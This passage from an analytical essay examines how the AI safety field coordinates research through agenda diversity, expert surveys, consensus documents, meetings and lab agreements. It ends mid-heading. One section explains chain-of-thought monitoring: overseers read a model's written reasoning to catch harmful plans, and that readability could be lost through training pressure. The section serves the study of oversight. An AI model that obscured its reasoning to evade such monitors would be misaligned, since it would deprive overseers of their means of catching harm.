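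The argument for dividing people between agendas applies to AI safety much better than the argument for giving them less information. In a field of a thousand people, the most crowded agendas are likely to have diminishing returns, even if nobody can measure them as neatly as in the example.

### Which duplication is useful?

Two teams doing the same experiment may be wasting effort or checking each other's results. Suppose a new lie detector for AI models has an even chance of working, and that an experiment gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. One favourable result raises the chance that the detector works to 80 per cent. A second, independent one raises it to 94 per cent, and a third to 98. The second experiment is well worth running if a lab is about to rely on the detector, but the third adds much less.

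Duplicating an experiment is most useful when the two teams can make different mistakes. If both use the same model and the same flawed set of test questions, the second result adds little. So a useful replication usually changes something, such as the model, the data or the people who wrote the code. Knowing about the first experiment helps the second team choose what to change. Secret duplication loses that benefit, and if neither team publishes, nobody can compare the results.

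The priority rule discourages even useful checks. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that Kitcher's and Strevens's defence of the rule relies on strong assumptions about how well findings replicate. If many first discoveries are wrong, a second team's check is valuable but earns little of the credit. Racing may also make the first result worse. In a companion study, Hill and Stein found that competition to publish first led structural biologists to rush and do poorer work.

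Researchers may worry more than they need to about rivals publishing first. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the chance of this happening while their own paper was under review. The average estimate was 27 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent in the data. The biologists also expected that being beaten would reduce their citations by 59 per cent, but the actual reduction was 21 per cent. If safety researchers have similar fears, some could talk about unfinished work at less risk than they think.

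Diversity can also lower the chance of success. If the field in the example moved one person from A to a third agenda with a ceiling of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success would fall from 70.6 to 70.1 per cent. The move would raise that chance only if the third agenda's ceiling were above about 4.5 per cent. An unpopular idea can easily have a ceiling that high, but its unpopularity alone doesn't justify moving someone to it.

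### Sharing results without choosing everyone's agenda

A researcher can think approach A is more promising than approach B and still work on B. Kitcher points out that this makes sense for a member of a community, though it would be strange for someone working alone. A field can therefore share its evidence widely, and even agree about what it shows, without everyone working on the same approach.

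A ranking of agendas is a poor guide to where the next person should work. With six people on A and four on B, an eleventh researcher would do very slightly more good on B (71.0 per cent against 70.9), even though A is twice as promising. The researchers who ranked interpretability and evaluations highest in 2024 may not have meant that those agendas needed more people. To choose an agenda, newcomers also need to know how many people already work on each one and what they have tried, including what failed.

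The problem in Zollman's example arises because shared results influence people's choices, but the four researchers could avoid it without hiding anything. If the two testing the new treatment had agreed beforehand to run at least two rounds, everyone could have seen the first results and the treatment would have had another chance. A funder can do much the same by supporting an unfashionable agenda for three years, with a review at the end and a clear idea of what would count as failure. The review matters as much as the funding, because diversity helps only if people eventually abandon the ideas that don't work.

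Some steering is still useful. When agendas complement each other, someone has to notice if half the work is missing and find people to do it. When an agenda needs several people to get started, a funder may need to hire them together, as Kitcher's laboratory head would. In both cases the funder fills a gap that individual choices would leave, and most researchers can still choose their own work.

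## Can surveys and joint documents give the field a shared agenda?

A funder can fill a gap only after someone has noticed it. Several groups have therefore tried to find out what AI safety researchers as a whole think is worth doing, either by surveying experts and ranking the answers or by getting many people to sign one text. The resulting lists of problems are useful, but few came with money or with anyone required to act on them, and only one seems to have affected what rival labs do.

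### Ranking 105 research areas

Most overviews of technical safety research list problems without saying which matter most. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, set out to rank them for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They divided the subject into 105 areas and asked experts to rate the ones they knew, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), against two statements. The first was that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion in damage. This measured importance. The second, which measured tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. They then calculated a score for each area:

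promise = average importance × average tractability

The highest possible score is 25. These five areas came top:

| Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
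| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The numbers in brackets are very small. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 answered. Their 546 assessments average about five per area, and 29 areas were left out of the ranking because they had two ratings or fewer. Only three people rated the importance of the first-placed area. If one of them had agreed instead of strongly agreeing, the area's score would have fallen to 19.8 and it would have come third.

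The broad pattern is more trustworthy than the exact order because it draws on many answers. Six of the top ten areas involve better tests for dangerous abilities. Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities in models came sixth, with 16 ratings, the most of any area. Theories of how training works came near the bottom, much as theory did in AE Studio's 2024 poll of alignment researchers.

Recruitment also affected the results. Most of the people invited had been first author on a paper that the survey cited as an example of one of the areas. They rated the subjects they knew best, so the ranking partly reflects how highly different groups of specialists think of their own work. The survey was anonymous, so there is no way to correct for this. Few researchers would say that their speciality is unimportant or that $10 million would not help it, yet O'Brien and colleagues take it as a strong sign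 of optimism that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable.

Agreement is also a poor measure of how much work in an area would reduce risk. An area that would cut the risk of disaster by a twentieth could score as highly as one that would halve it, if all respondents strongly agreed that both reductions were significant. The survey also did not cover how many people already work on each area.

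Some areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. Controlling who and what can reach a model scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, and protecting the supply chain of software and components scored 4.57 and 3.00. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such work needs larger programmes lasting two to five years. A big funder may find this advice more useful than the list of highest-ranked areas.

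### A different way to count votes

Irregular, a company that tests the security of frontier models, worked with RAND on a narrower subject: protecting AI systems from theft and attack, and containing AI agents that might turn on the systems they run on. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, describe the process. Five interviews helped to produce an initial list of 60 projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met, extended the list and scored each project's importance. Seven others scored the effort it would take, and researchers counted the public projects that already had the same aim. The final list had 68 projects, scored as follows:

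cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

The 1 stands for the new project. The formula assumes that every group working on a problem contributes equally, so a new project gets half the credit if one group is already there and a tenth if nine are. This accounts for crowding, which O'Brien and colleagues' formula leaves out.

The importance scores also work differently, because the researchers converted the experts' 1-to-5 ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of the scoring guide. If half the experts give a project 5 and half give it 3, while everyone gives another project 4, both average 4 on the original scale. On the converted scale, the first averages 50.5 and the second 10. This seems right if a few projects matter far more than the rest, but it gives each expert a lot of influence. If all 14 experts scored a project, one of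 them changing a 4 to a 5 would raise its average by 6.4 points. Fewer than 12 points separate the highest-scoring project from the tenth, so two experts making that change could have moved the tenth to the top.

The experts gave their highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI. They gave their highest cost-effectiveness score to a hub for security guidance and training materials, although its importance score was less than a fifth of the strategy's. Confidential computing, which protects a model's weights and data while chips are processing them, scored almost five times as high as the hub for importance but only about a hundredth as high for cost-effectiveness. According to Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to execute. O'Brien and colleagues'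 respondents had reached a similar view of confidential computing, rating it 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability. The agreement is encouraging because the two studies recruited their experts separately and combined the answers differently.

Only one project, a set of protocols for auditing AI companies and their systems, reached the top ten on both measures. Irregular sells such audits, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Gekker and colleagues disclose this at length, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for signs of bias. Auditing may well deserve its place, but a funder should still want to see it do as well in a study by people who don't sell audits.

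### Asking the same people three times

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Someone who misunderstood a question can correct their answer, and a junior researcher can't defer to a famous one because nobody knows who wrote what. People may still move their answers towards the average just because it is the average, which is why the written reasons matter.

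Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 214 of them completed every round. On the questions of who was vulnerable and who was responsible, the study counted answers as a consensus only if at least 90 per cent fell within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent matched it exactly.

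The experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 out of 5 on nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Users and the wider public were the most vulnerable, but the experts held them at most moderately responsible. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that part of the aim was to figure out "who needs to do what differently".

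The study only partly answers that question. It defined responsibility as a mix of duty, ability and causal influence, so a lab and a regulator that both score 5 could each reasonably expect the other to go first. Saeri and colleagues warn that responsibility shared among many people can end up belonging to nobody.

The experts agreed less about which risks to worry about. Only 27 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, among their three greatest concerns. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in a danger tend to give higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, so these figures may be too high.

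The main limitation for setting a research agenda is that nobody asked the experts which remedies would work. Researchers may have no promising way to work on a severe risk, while a moderate one may be easy to fix.

### What over a hundred people could agree on in Singapore

A joint document usually has to leave out disagreements among experts that a survey could report. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) started from existing agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A committee of eight wrote a draft, and more than 100 people from 11 countries commented on it in writing and at a conference in April 2025. After several rounds of changes, the text kept the points that had broad consensus.

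The document left out AI policy research. It didn't rank its priorities, so no participant had to accept that their subject mattered less than someone else's. The participants had also used conflicting definitions of basic terms such as "alignment" and "control". The document defined each term without claiming that its definitions were better than the alternatives.

These choices allowed people who rarely sign anything together to contribute. Contributors to the second edition, in July 2026, came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Both editions identify topics where competitors could share work with little disadvantage to themselves, such as risk thresholds and ways to verify each other's claims, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information.

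*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds a fourth main area, on helping society withstand the failures and misuse that get past other safeguards. It also observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. How to create those incentives is a question for policy research, which this second edition also excludes, although it now includes a guide that sorts the technical priorities by policy area.

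Any effect on funding is hard to find. The 2026 edition expresses the hope that it will inform research funding. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, Singaporean officials who worked on the first edition call it a roadmap and a common language, but name no grant or laboratory programme that followed from it. Singapore is the most likely place to find an effect. The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) reports that the government will spend over S$1 billion by 2030, with responsible AI among the priorities. The government might well have done so without the Consensus.

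### A shared account of the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead summarises what researchers know about the abilities of general-purpose AI, its risks and ways to manage those risks. It grew out of the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, chairs it. More than 100 experts contribute, and a panel nominated by governments and international bodies comments on the drafts, but the writers decide what goes in.

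The report makes no policy recommendations. That makes it easier for governments with very different policies to support, and 29 governments back it. It also means readers can accept every finding and still disagree about whether to fund interpretability or stop a training run.

The International AI Safety Report has most clearly influenced other documents. The Singapore Consensus took much of its structure and many of its research proposals from the report's first edition, and is meant as a companion that concentrates on what to study next. An agreed account of the evidence can save officials and researchers from arguing about basic facts, which is very useful in a field where technical and policy people often start from different assumptions. But it's hard to point to a grant or a lab's project that exists because of the report.

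### Rival labs on readable reasoning

Many current models reason in writing before they answer. Another AI system can read this text, called a chain of thought, and flag anything suspicious, which gives overseers an unusual chance to catch a model planning something harmful. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) that developers should take care not to lose this chance.

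The argument depends on how the models work. A transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation before it produces the next piece of text. For a long calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text serves as its working memory. People can usually follow this text because the model learned to write from human language. But developers could make the text less informative by rewarding reasoning that looks good, or switch to a design that reasons in numbers instead of text.

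Korbak works at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, and the three senior authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The paper was signed by 41 people, speaking for themselves, not their employers. They asked developers to create standard tests of how well an overseer can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results when they release a model, and consider those results when deciding what to train or release.

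All three requests leave the final decision to the lab. A developer could measure how readable a model's reasoning is, publish the figure and then release a less readable model because it had other advantages. Korbak and colleagues would consider a small loss of readability acceptable if, for example, supervising the reasoning directly made the model much better behaved. They warn that a firm promise to preserve readable reasoning could rule out better safety methods.

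They also make no recommendation about showing the reasoning to users. Users might report problems that the company had missed, but the company might then train its models to produce more respectable-looking reasoning, which would make problems harder to spot. These are good technical reasons for caution, but caution also made the paper easier for employees of competing companies to sign, and an outsider can't tell how much that mattered.

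More happened after this paper than after the other documents. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* introduced 13 tests and called on researchers across the industry to keep models' reasoning readable for as long as possible. OpenAI later released data and code for many of the tests so that other developers could report comparable results. It also added scores to its published documentation for several older models. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all begun to discuss the subject in the documents they publish with new models.

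OpenAI might have built its tests without the joint paper, since its staff had published research on monitoring reasoning earlier in 2025 and one of them was a senior author of the paper. OpenAI's chief scientist was also an author, which probably helped, because people with that much influence inside a lab can put their own recommendations into practice. Few contributors to the Singapore Consensus could redirect a frontier lab's research.

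Developers have not yet settled on a common standard. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) responds to the earlier paper's call for measurement but proposes two measures that need fewer resources: whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and whether it covers the steps needed to reach the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators and finds that none of the three big labs disclosed all of them. Later findings have supported the original worry that reasoning might not stay readable.

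### How particle physicists turn a wish list into a budget

American particle physics is an example of a field whose funding depends on a shared agenda. About once a decade, its physicists hold a long planning exercise called Snowmass, most recently completed in July 2022. Anyone in the field can propose an experiment, write a paper supporting it or join a working group. The participants collect and compare ideas, but others rank them.

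The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, which pay for most of the work, then ask a much smaller group, the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5), for a ten-year plan. The agencies give P5 more than one budget scenario, so it has to decide what to delay or drop if money is tight. In 2014 P5 advised them to turn a planned American neutrino experiment into an international one. They did, and the resulting experiment, DUNE, is now under construction.

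The plan is only advice. In 2023 the panel's first choice among new large projects was CMB-S4, a set of telescopes for studying the afterglow of the Big Bang, but the agencies withdrew their support in 2025. Still, anyone could see that the agencies had departed from the panel's recommendation.

P5's ranking is more informative than a survey's because P5 had to work within a fixed budget. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey could say that any number of areas deserved another $10 million. Giving that much to each of the top 15 would cost $150 million, and the survey gives little idea of what respondents would cut if they had only $50 million. A funder could instead ask them to divide a fixed sum.

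AI safety couldn't copy the whole process. No pair of agencies pays for most of the work, and the labs fund their own researchers. Physicists need a national plan because none of them can build a particle accelerator alone, but an AI safety researcher can test an idea on a small model without one. Ten-year plans would also go out of date quickly. O'Brien and colleagues noted in May 2025 that new problems had appeared since their survey closed in March.

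But some safety work resembles particle physics more than the rest does. Secure hardware for running frontier models is expensive, takes years to build and needs cooperation between companies and governments. Respondents to both surveys rated this kind of work important and difficult. A panel with a real budget could compare a few such projects and recommend an order, without telling other researchers what to study.

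### Letting applicants respond to an offer

A funder can issue a call for proposals without agreement in the field, by publishing a list of topics and a budget and then choosing among the applicants. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Coefficient Giving planned to spend $40 million on 21 areas, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour, through a call that closed in April 2025. That is an average of about $1.9 million per area, less than a fifth of the sum the survey asked experts to imagine.

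The UK AI Security Institute launched a similar fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. It began with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. It offered grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. Anthropic was an early partner. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had reached £27 million, and the institute had announced its first 60 grants.

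The institute wrote its own agenda for the fund and aimed much of it at people outside AI safety. It broke alignment down into questions for specialists in subjects such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. A vote among existing safety researchers might not have paid for this, given how low theory came in the 2024 poll. (The theory that O'Brien and colleagues' respondents rated lowest was mostly about why training works, so their survey is weaker evidence on this point.)

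Unlike a survey, a call for proposals shows the funder what people intend to do, so the funder can catch duplication before work begins. The funder also learns if nobody applies to work on a topic it considers urgent.

The weakness is that a few people choose the topics, and their mistakes affect everyone who needs the money. Applicants may also use the call's wording to describe work they had already planned. A list of 60 grants shows what a fund has supported, but not whether anyone changed their research plans. The institute could find out by asking successful and unsuccessful applicants what they worked on afterwards.

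### Does consensus favour established agendas?

A new idea is at a disadvantage in any exercise that counts opinions, because few people have an opinion about it. O'Brien and colleagues found most of their experts through published papers, so an area needed published work before it could attract many ratings. The 29 areas with too few ratings could not appear in the ranking. The survey also put slow work at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, because it asked what $10 million could achieve in two years. In Singapore, a proposal that only five people understood would have had little chance of surviving several rounds of comments from a hundred people.

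Yet several of these efforts helped newer subjects. Every area involving interactions between several AI systems ranked in the top 30 of the 105. Korbak and colleagues published their paper only ten months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Gekker and colleagues designed their formula to favour uncrowded problems, perhaps too strongly. It can count only public work, so a problem that labs are studying in secret may look neglected. It also gives a newcomer little credit for joining nine other groups, even if the newcomer has exactly the skills they lack.

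O'Brien and colleagues argue that without a ranking to consult, funders and newcomers will tend to follow the most visible labs and the prevailing approaches. A survey that covers 105 areas, even unevenly, at least introduces some unfamiliar ones to a funder who might otherwise have relied on advice from a few friends.

Averages are a more serious problem, because they hide the difference between a mediocre idea and a divisive one. If half the experts give an idea 5 and half give it 1, it averages 3, the same as an idea that everyone rates 3. The case for dividing researchers between agendas is also a reason for somebody to try the divisive idea, but ranking ideas by their averages would put it nowhere near the top. The experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey agreed most about tests and monitoring, and disagreed most about how to put safeguards into practice, including hardware security.

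A funder could spend most of its budget on areas with high average scores and reserve the rest for ideas that have a few strong supporters, even if they also have strong critics. Surveys already collect the ratings needed to find such ideas. But many areas have only three or four ratings, so an apparent split in the field may reflect one person's low rating, and the funder should ask more people before relying on it.

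## Do regular meetings improve coordination?

Experts who meet can ask each other why they gave opposite ratings, which they can't do by filling in a survey. Studies of medical researchers and political scientists suggest that meetings lead to more joint work, though the effect on any one pair of people is small. How much AI safety would gain depends on who meets and how much their employers let them say.

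### What different meetings are good for

Open conferences suit people who don't yet know whom to talk to. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, headed by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a government summit there. It welcomes both safety and ethics researchers, who mostly publish separately. But lab staff are unlikely to say anything their company hasn't cleared when competitors and journalists are listening.

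Some open meetings have a narrower purpose. In April 2026 the US National Academies held a two-day meeting in Washington to identify research priorities for AI security. The programme, *Securing AI Systems* (2026), lists panels followed by discussions with people in the room and online, and one session on what "AI security" means and how it differs from AI safety. Speakers came from Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia but not from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so attendees were better placed to clarify terms than to learn what the latter three were planning.

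FAR.AI's alignment workshops are by invitation and often take place alongside a big machine learning conference, so researchers already travelling to it need only add a day or two. The December 2025 workshop in San Diego came just before NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences. Because the organisers invite people who know the subject, speakers can present half-finished work and hear objections before spending another year on it.

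The main argument for closed leaders' forums is that executives, even if they know less about the technical details, can delay a release or move a team to another problem, which researchers at a workshop usually can't do.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao called on developers to show that their systems are safe before deploying them. They also called on countries to agree on red lines that others could verify. Scientists can explore such ideas before their governments are ready to, but they can't commit them to anything.

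Government summits can improve coordination, at least on paper. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026. A summit also gives negotiators a deadline. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). But a distant deadline can be an excuse to wait, and Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) mentions a report that Burnham thinks November 2027 would be too late.

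People in shared offices such as Constellation and LISA can ask a small question on the day it comes up, without waiting for a scheduled meeting, whereas people who meet once a year would save it or forget it. This probably makes shared offices the best way to catch duplicated work early, but only among people who have desks there.

### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute organised the two best-known early meetings. At the first, in Puerto Rico in January 2015, AI researchers from universities and companies met people who worried about where the technology was going. The meeting led to an open letter on research priorities, which thousands of people later signed. Elon Musk, who had attended, gave $10 million for research, and that summer the institute awarded about $7 million, mostly Musk's, to 37 projects. Musk might have given the money anyway, but the grants can be traced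 to the meeting in a few steps, and without them some recipients would presumably have worked on something else.

The second meeting, held at Asilomar in California in January 2017, had more than 100 participants. They drew up a list of principles and kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of them supported. California's legislature endorsed the list in 2018. One principle was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. But the list gave nobody a specific task or deadline, and it is hard to identify a decision at a lab that would have been different without it.

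### Two tests from other sciences

People who choose to go to the same meeting usually have a lot in common already, so counting their later joint projects can't show what the meeting added. To avoid this problem, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues randomly assigned researchers to 90-minute sessions for sharing information about their work, as part of a grant competition at Harvard Medical School (*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, 2017). The team then checked which pairs of researchers applied for a grant together.

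Sharing a session made a pair 75 per cent more likely to apply together, but the absolute increase was small. According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary under the same title, the chance rose from 0.16 to 0.28 per cent per pair. A session of 30 people contains 435 pairs, so the expected number of joint applications would rise from about 0.7 to 1.2, or about one extra application for every two sessions. The estimate is rough because so few pairs applied together.

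Even so, the session took only an hour and a half. These researchers worked at the same institution and could apply for the same funding, so if they were missing suitable partners nearby, people spread across a hundred organisations probably miss more. The Harvard data also give some support for shared offices. Working in the same hospital and the same clinical area had roughly three times the effect of the session, although nobody assigned hospitals or clinical areas at random.

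The session had a larger effect on pairs with the same specialisation. *Engineering serendipity*, a study of knowledge sharing between scientists, suggests this is because people tend to find working with others like themselves more rewarding and less risky. A 90-minute workshop meant to bring governance and technical researchers together might therefore do more for two interpretability researchers.

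The other test comes from 2012, when Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting shortly before it was due to start. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin used data on 17,467 academics to see how the cancellation affected their collaborations. They used difference-in-differences, which takes the change among people affected by an event and subtracts the change among similar people who weren't affected. The result is a reasonable estimate of the event's effect, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

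The cancellation made people 16 per cent less likely to write an article with someone else who had planned to attend. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm*, which covered an earlier presentation of the research, reports that 548 joint papers appeared instead of an expected 624. Academics who worked far apart on closely related subjects lost the most.

These political scientists could still have emailed each other, but evidently many didn't, or email was no substitute for talking at the meeting. Fewer joint papers doesn't necessarily mean less knowledge, because the researchers may have spent the time writing alone or with other people. Campos and colleagues also report that when meetings went ahead, collaborations between attendees were associated with more successful papers, particularly if the team was new or its members worked in different places. This is weaker evidence than the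 cancellation because ambitious researchers may be more likely to attend.

### Would rival labs gain as much?

The effort of finding a suitable partner held back the Harvard researchers and the political scientists, who were mostly free to discuss their work once they had met. Nonprofits, universities and policy groups have the same difficulty. For example, the contractor who mapped the field in 2026 had never heard of the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, but might have learned of it at a good conference.

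A safety researcher at Anthropic, on the other hand, probably knows who does the same job at OpenAI but lacks permission to talk about unpublished results, and meeting in person doesn't change that. Meetings should therefore produce fewer joint projects between labs than the 75 per cent figure suggests, though they may still produce some. Staff of both companies have written a paper with Apollo Research, and an outside group looking for such co-authors needs somewhere to meet them.

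Meetings can also improve coordination without producing joint grants or papers. For example, two teams might discover over lunch that they are building the same test, and one might drop it. Neither study would have counted this, because it leaves the teams with less reason to write a paper together. Counting joint grants and papers would also miss some of the harm a meeting can do. If a meeting persuades everyone to work on the same fashionable agenda, joint papers may increase while the field's chance of success falls.

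### From Dumfries House to Buckingham Palace

The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are a recent example of a text produced by a closed meeting. About a week before the meeting, *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) reported that King Charles would host about 30 senior figures from the AI industry at Dumfries House in Scotland. The guest list was private, and the few known names came from a single anonymous source. A royal official said the King would listen and encourage debate rather than offer his own views.

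At the meeting on 17 September, the King called for "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026) lists Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI chief financial officer Sarah Friar and British AI minister Kanishka Narayan as attendees, and says that Buckingham Palace also expected someone from Anthropic. The industry was divided at the time over a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive for companies and countries to plan a coordinated slowdown. Huang, who had criticised the idea, told the meeting that each company should hold back its own products until they were safe enough.

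The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions of international affairs, then ran confidential talks on the wording and published ten principles on 4 December, eleven weeks after the meeting. The King held a reception at Buckingham Palace to mark the occasion. In the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), its director, James Arroyo, says the gathering would not have been possible without the King. This is plausible, because the King doesn't sell AI models and Britain isn't one of the two countries leading the race, so rivals could accept the invitation without seeming to give way to each other.

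It is less clear whether anyone signed. In LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft are "signatories", a description taken from the BBC. The Ditchley Foundation says only that people from these companies, Amazon and other technology companies contributed, and Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, says that the five-page text has no list of signatories. Contributing to a draft is a weaker act than signing the result, and a company that later wanted to distance itself could make use of the difference. (The Paris Call, a declaration from November, does have named signers.)

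Most of the headings are very general. "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" would suit both someone who wants a coordinated slowdown and someone who, like Huang, wants each company to decide for itself. The practical implications under the headings are more specific. For example, Thesis9 reports that anyone affected by a very important decision in health or justice should be able to appeal to a human if AI played a part in it. Faisal says the text also lets only humans decide to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or freedom.

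None of this requires a company to act by a particular date, and no organization checks whether it has. The foundation says it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will move their own systems to new cryptography in the first half of 2027, so anyone can check in July 2027 whether they did.

In The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), Hassabis praises the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about values and people's relationship with technology. A meeting can reasonably aim to address those questions, but coordination also depends on labs knowing what each will do if one of them trains a dangerous model, and they can't learn that from shared values.

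### The case against meetings

Organisers tend to invite people they already know. Hassabis was at Asilomar in 2017 and at Dumfries House in 2026, and the Meta Coordination Forum's 2023 survey reached mostly experts known to a few experienced staff. This is fair for a leaders' forum, because a small meeting needs people with the authority to act and strangers make frank conversation harder. The case is much weaker for a research workshop, because researchers who see each other every month have the least to learn from meeting again. Distant colleagues lost the most from the hurricane, so an organiser who wants new collaborations should probably offer any extra place to someone from another city whom nobody on the committee has met.

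These people are also the most likely to have trouble getting to meetings. Flights are expensive, and a visa may not arrive in time. Holding meetings in different countries spreads the burden of travel. Online attendance lets people hear talks and question panels, but it probably does less to produce the chance conversations that start projects. Neither study tested online meetings, but the political scientists would have lost fewer papers if messages were an adequate substitute for meeting in person.

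Confidentiality excludes people in a different way. The King said that drafting the Dumfries House text had involved "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but outsiders don't know what the disagreements were about. A researcher choosing what to study would learn more from a list of them than from ten principles that everyone could accept. Organisers could publish the main disagreements without saying who held which view, though this would work better for a workshop of a hundred than for a small group, where readers might guess. Complete openness would be a poor remedy, because companies would send people to read out prepared statements.

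The most serious worry is that a statement can replace action. Companies get credit for attending, politicians get publicity, and pressure for rules may ease. Russell welcomed the principles but told the BBC, as Thesis9 reports, that companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. Campaigners and regulators can still quote a public text against a company that ignores it, but this works only if the text is specific enough to make a breach clear. A company that makes it impossible to appeal to a human has clearly departed from the Dumfries House text, but almost any company could claim to have met its call for prudence.

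### What an organiser could measure

Most organisers could learn more about the effects of their meetings with little extra work. A workshop with more qualified applicants than places can allocate the last twenty places by lottery, then compare the lottery's winners and losers a year later. Organisers who don't want to turn anyone away at random can instead randomise who shares a session, as Harvard did.

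A single workshop is too small to measure its effect on collaboration by counting joint papers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one at Harvard, an organiser would need about 24,000 pairs of people who had shared a session and another 24,000 who had not. A workshop of 100 people has only 4,950 pairs altogether. Organisers could pool results from many meetings, or measure something that happens more often than joint papers.

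Changes of plan are a good measure of whether a meeting improved coordination. Participants could write down what they expect to work on for the next six months, then report afterwards what they changed and why. Their reports would show, for example, whether a team dropped a duplicate test. People may give a pleasant meeting too much credit, so it would help to compare their answers with those of applicants who missed out in a random draw for places. Organisers could also ask participants to predict one another's views at the start and again at the end. In 2024, alignment researchers misjudged how soon their colleagues expected AGI, a mistake that a day of conversation ought to correct.

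Network distance is a useful measure for meetings meant to link separate communities. *Using social network analysis to design and evaluate CTSA pilot programs* (Okraku, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2018) describes a University of Florida trial that uses it. The researchers mapped who had written papers or held grants together, paired similar research communities, and randomly chose one community in each pair for the treatment. In each chosen community, they picked two people who had not worked together for three years and whose collaboration would most shorten the average path between researchers, and offered them money to start a project.

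The five-person network of Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Ella shows why it matters which pair works together. The average distance between members is 1.7 links. If Ana and Ella wrote a paper together, that would fall to 1.4, and safety and ethics would stay connected even if Chloe left. A paper by Chloe and Ella would reduce the average distance just as much, but the connection between the two fields would still depend on Chloe.

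Leaders' forums need a simpler test, because few people attend and their organisations' next actions are what matter. In December 2027 the Ditchley Foundation could ask each company that helped draft the principles what it had changed to allow appeals to a human, then publish the replies and name any companies that didn't reply.

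## What have agreements between the labs achieved?

Labs can also agree in writing on what each will hand over, who will check and what happens if one of them breaks the agreement. Their agreements since 2025 are fairly clear about what the companies will do but vaguer about checks, and they include almost nothing on penalties. They have still led to some shared warnings, a round of tests on each other's models and, probably, a fix to one lab's monitoring.

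### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

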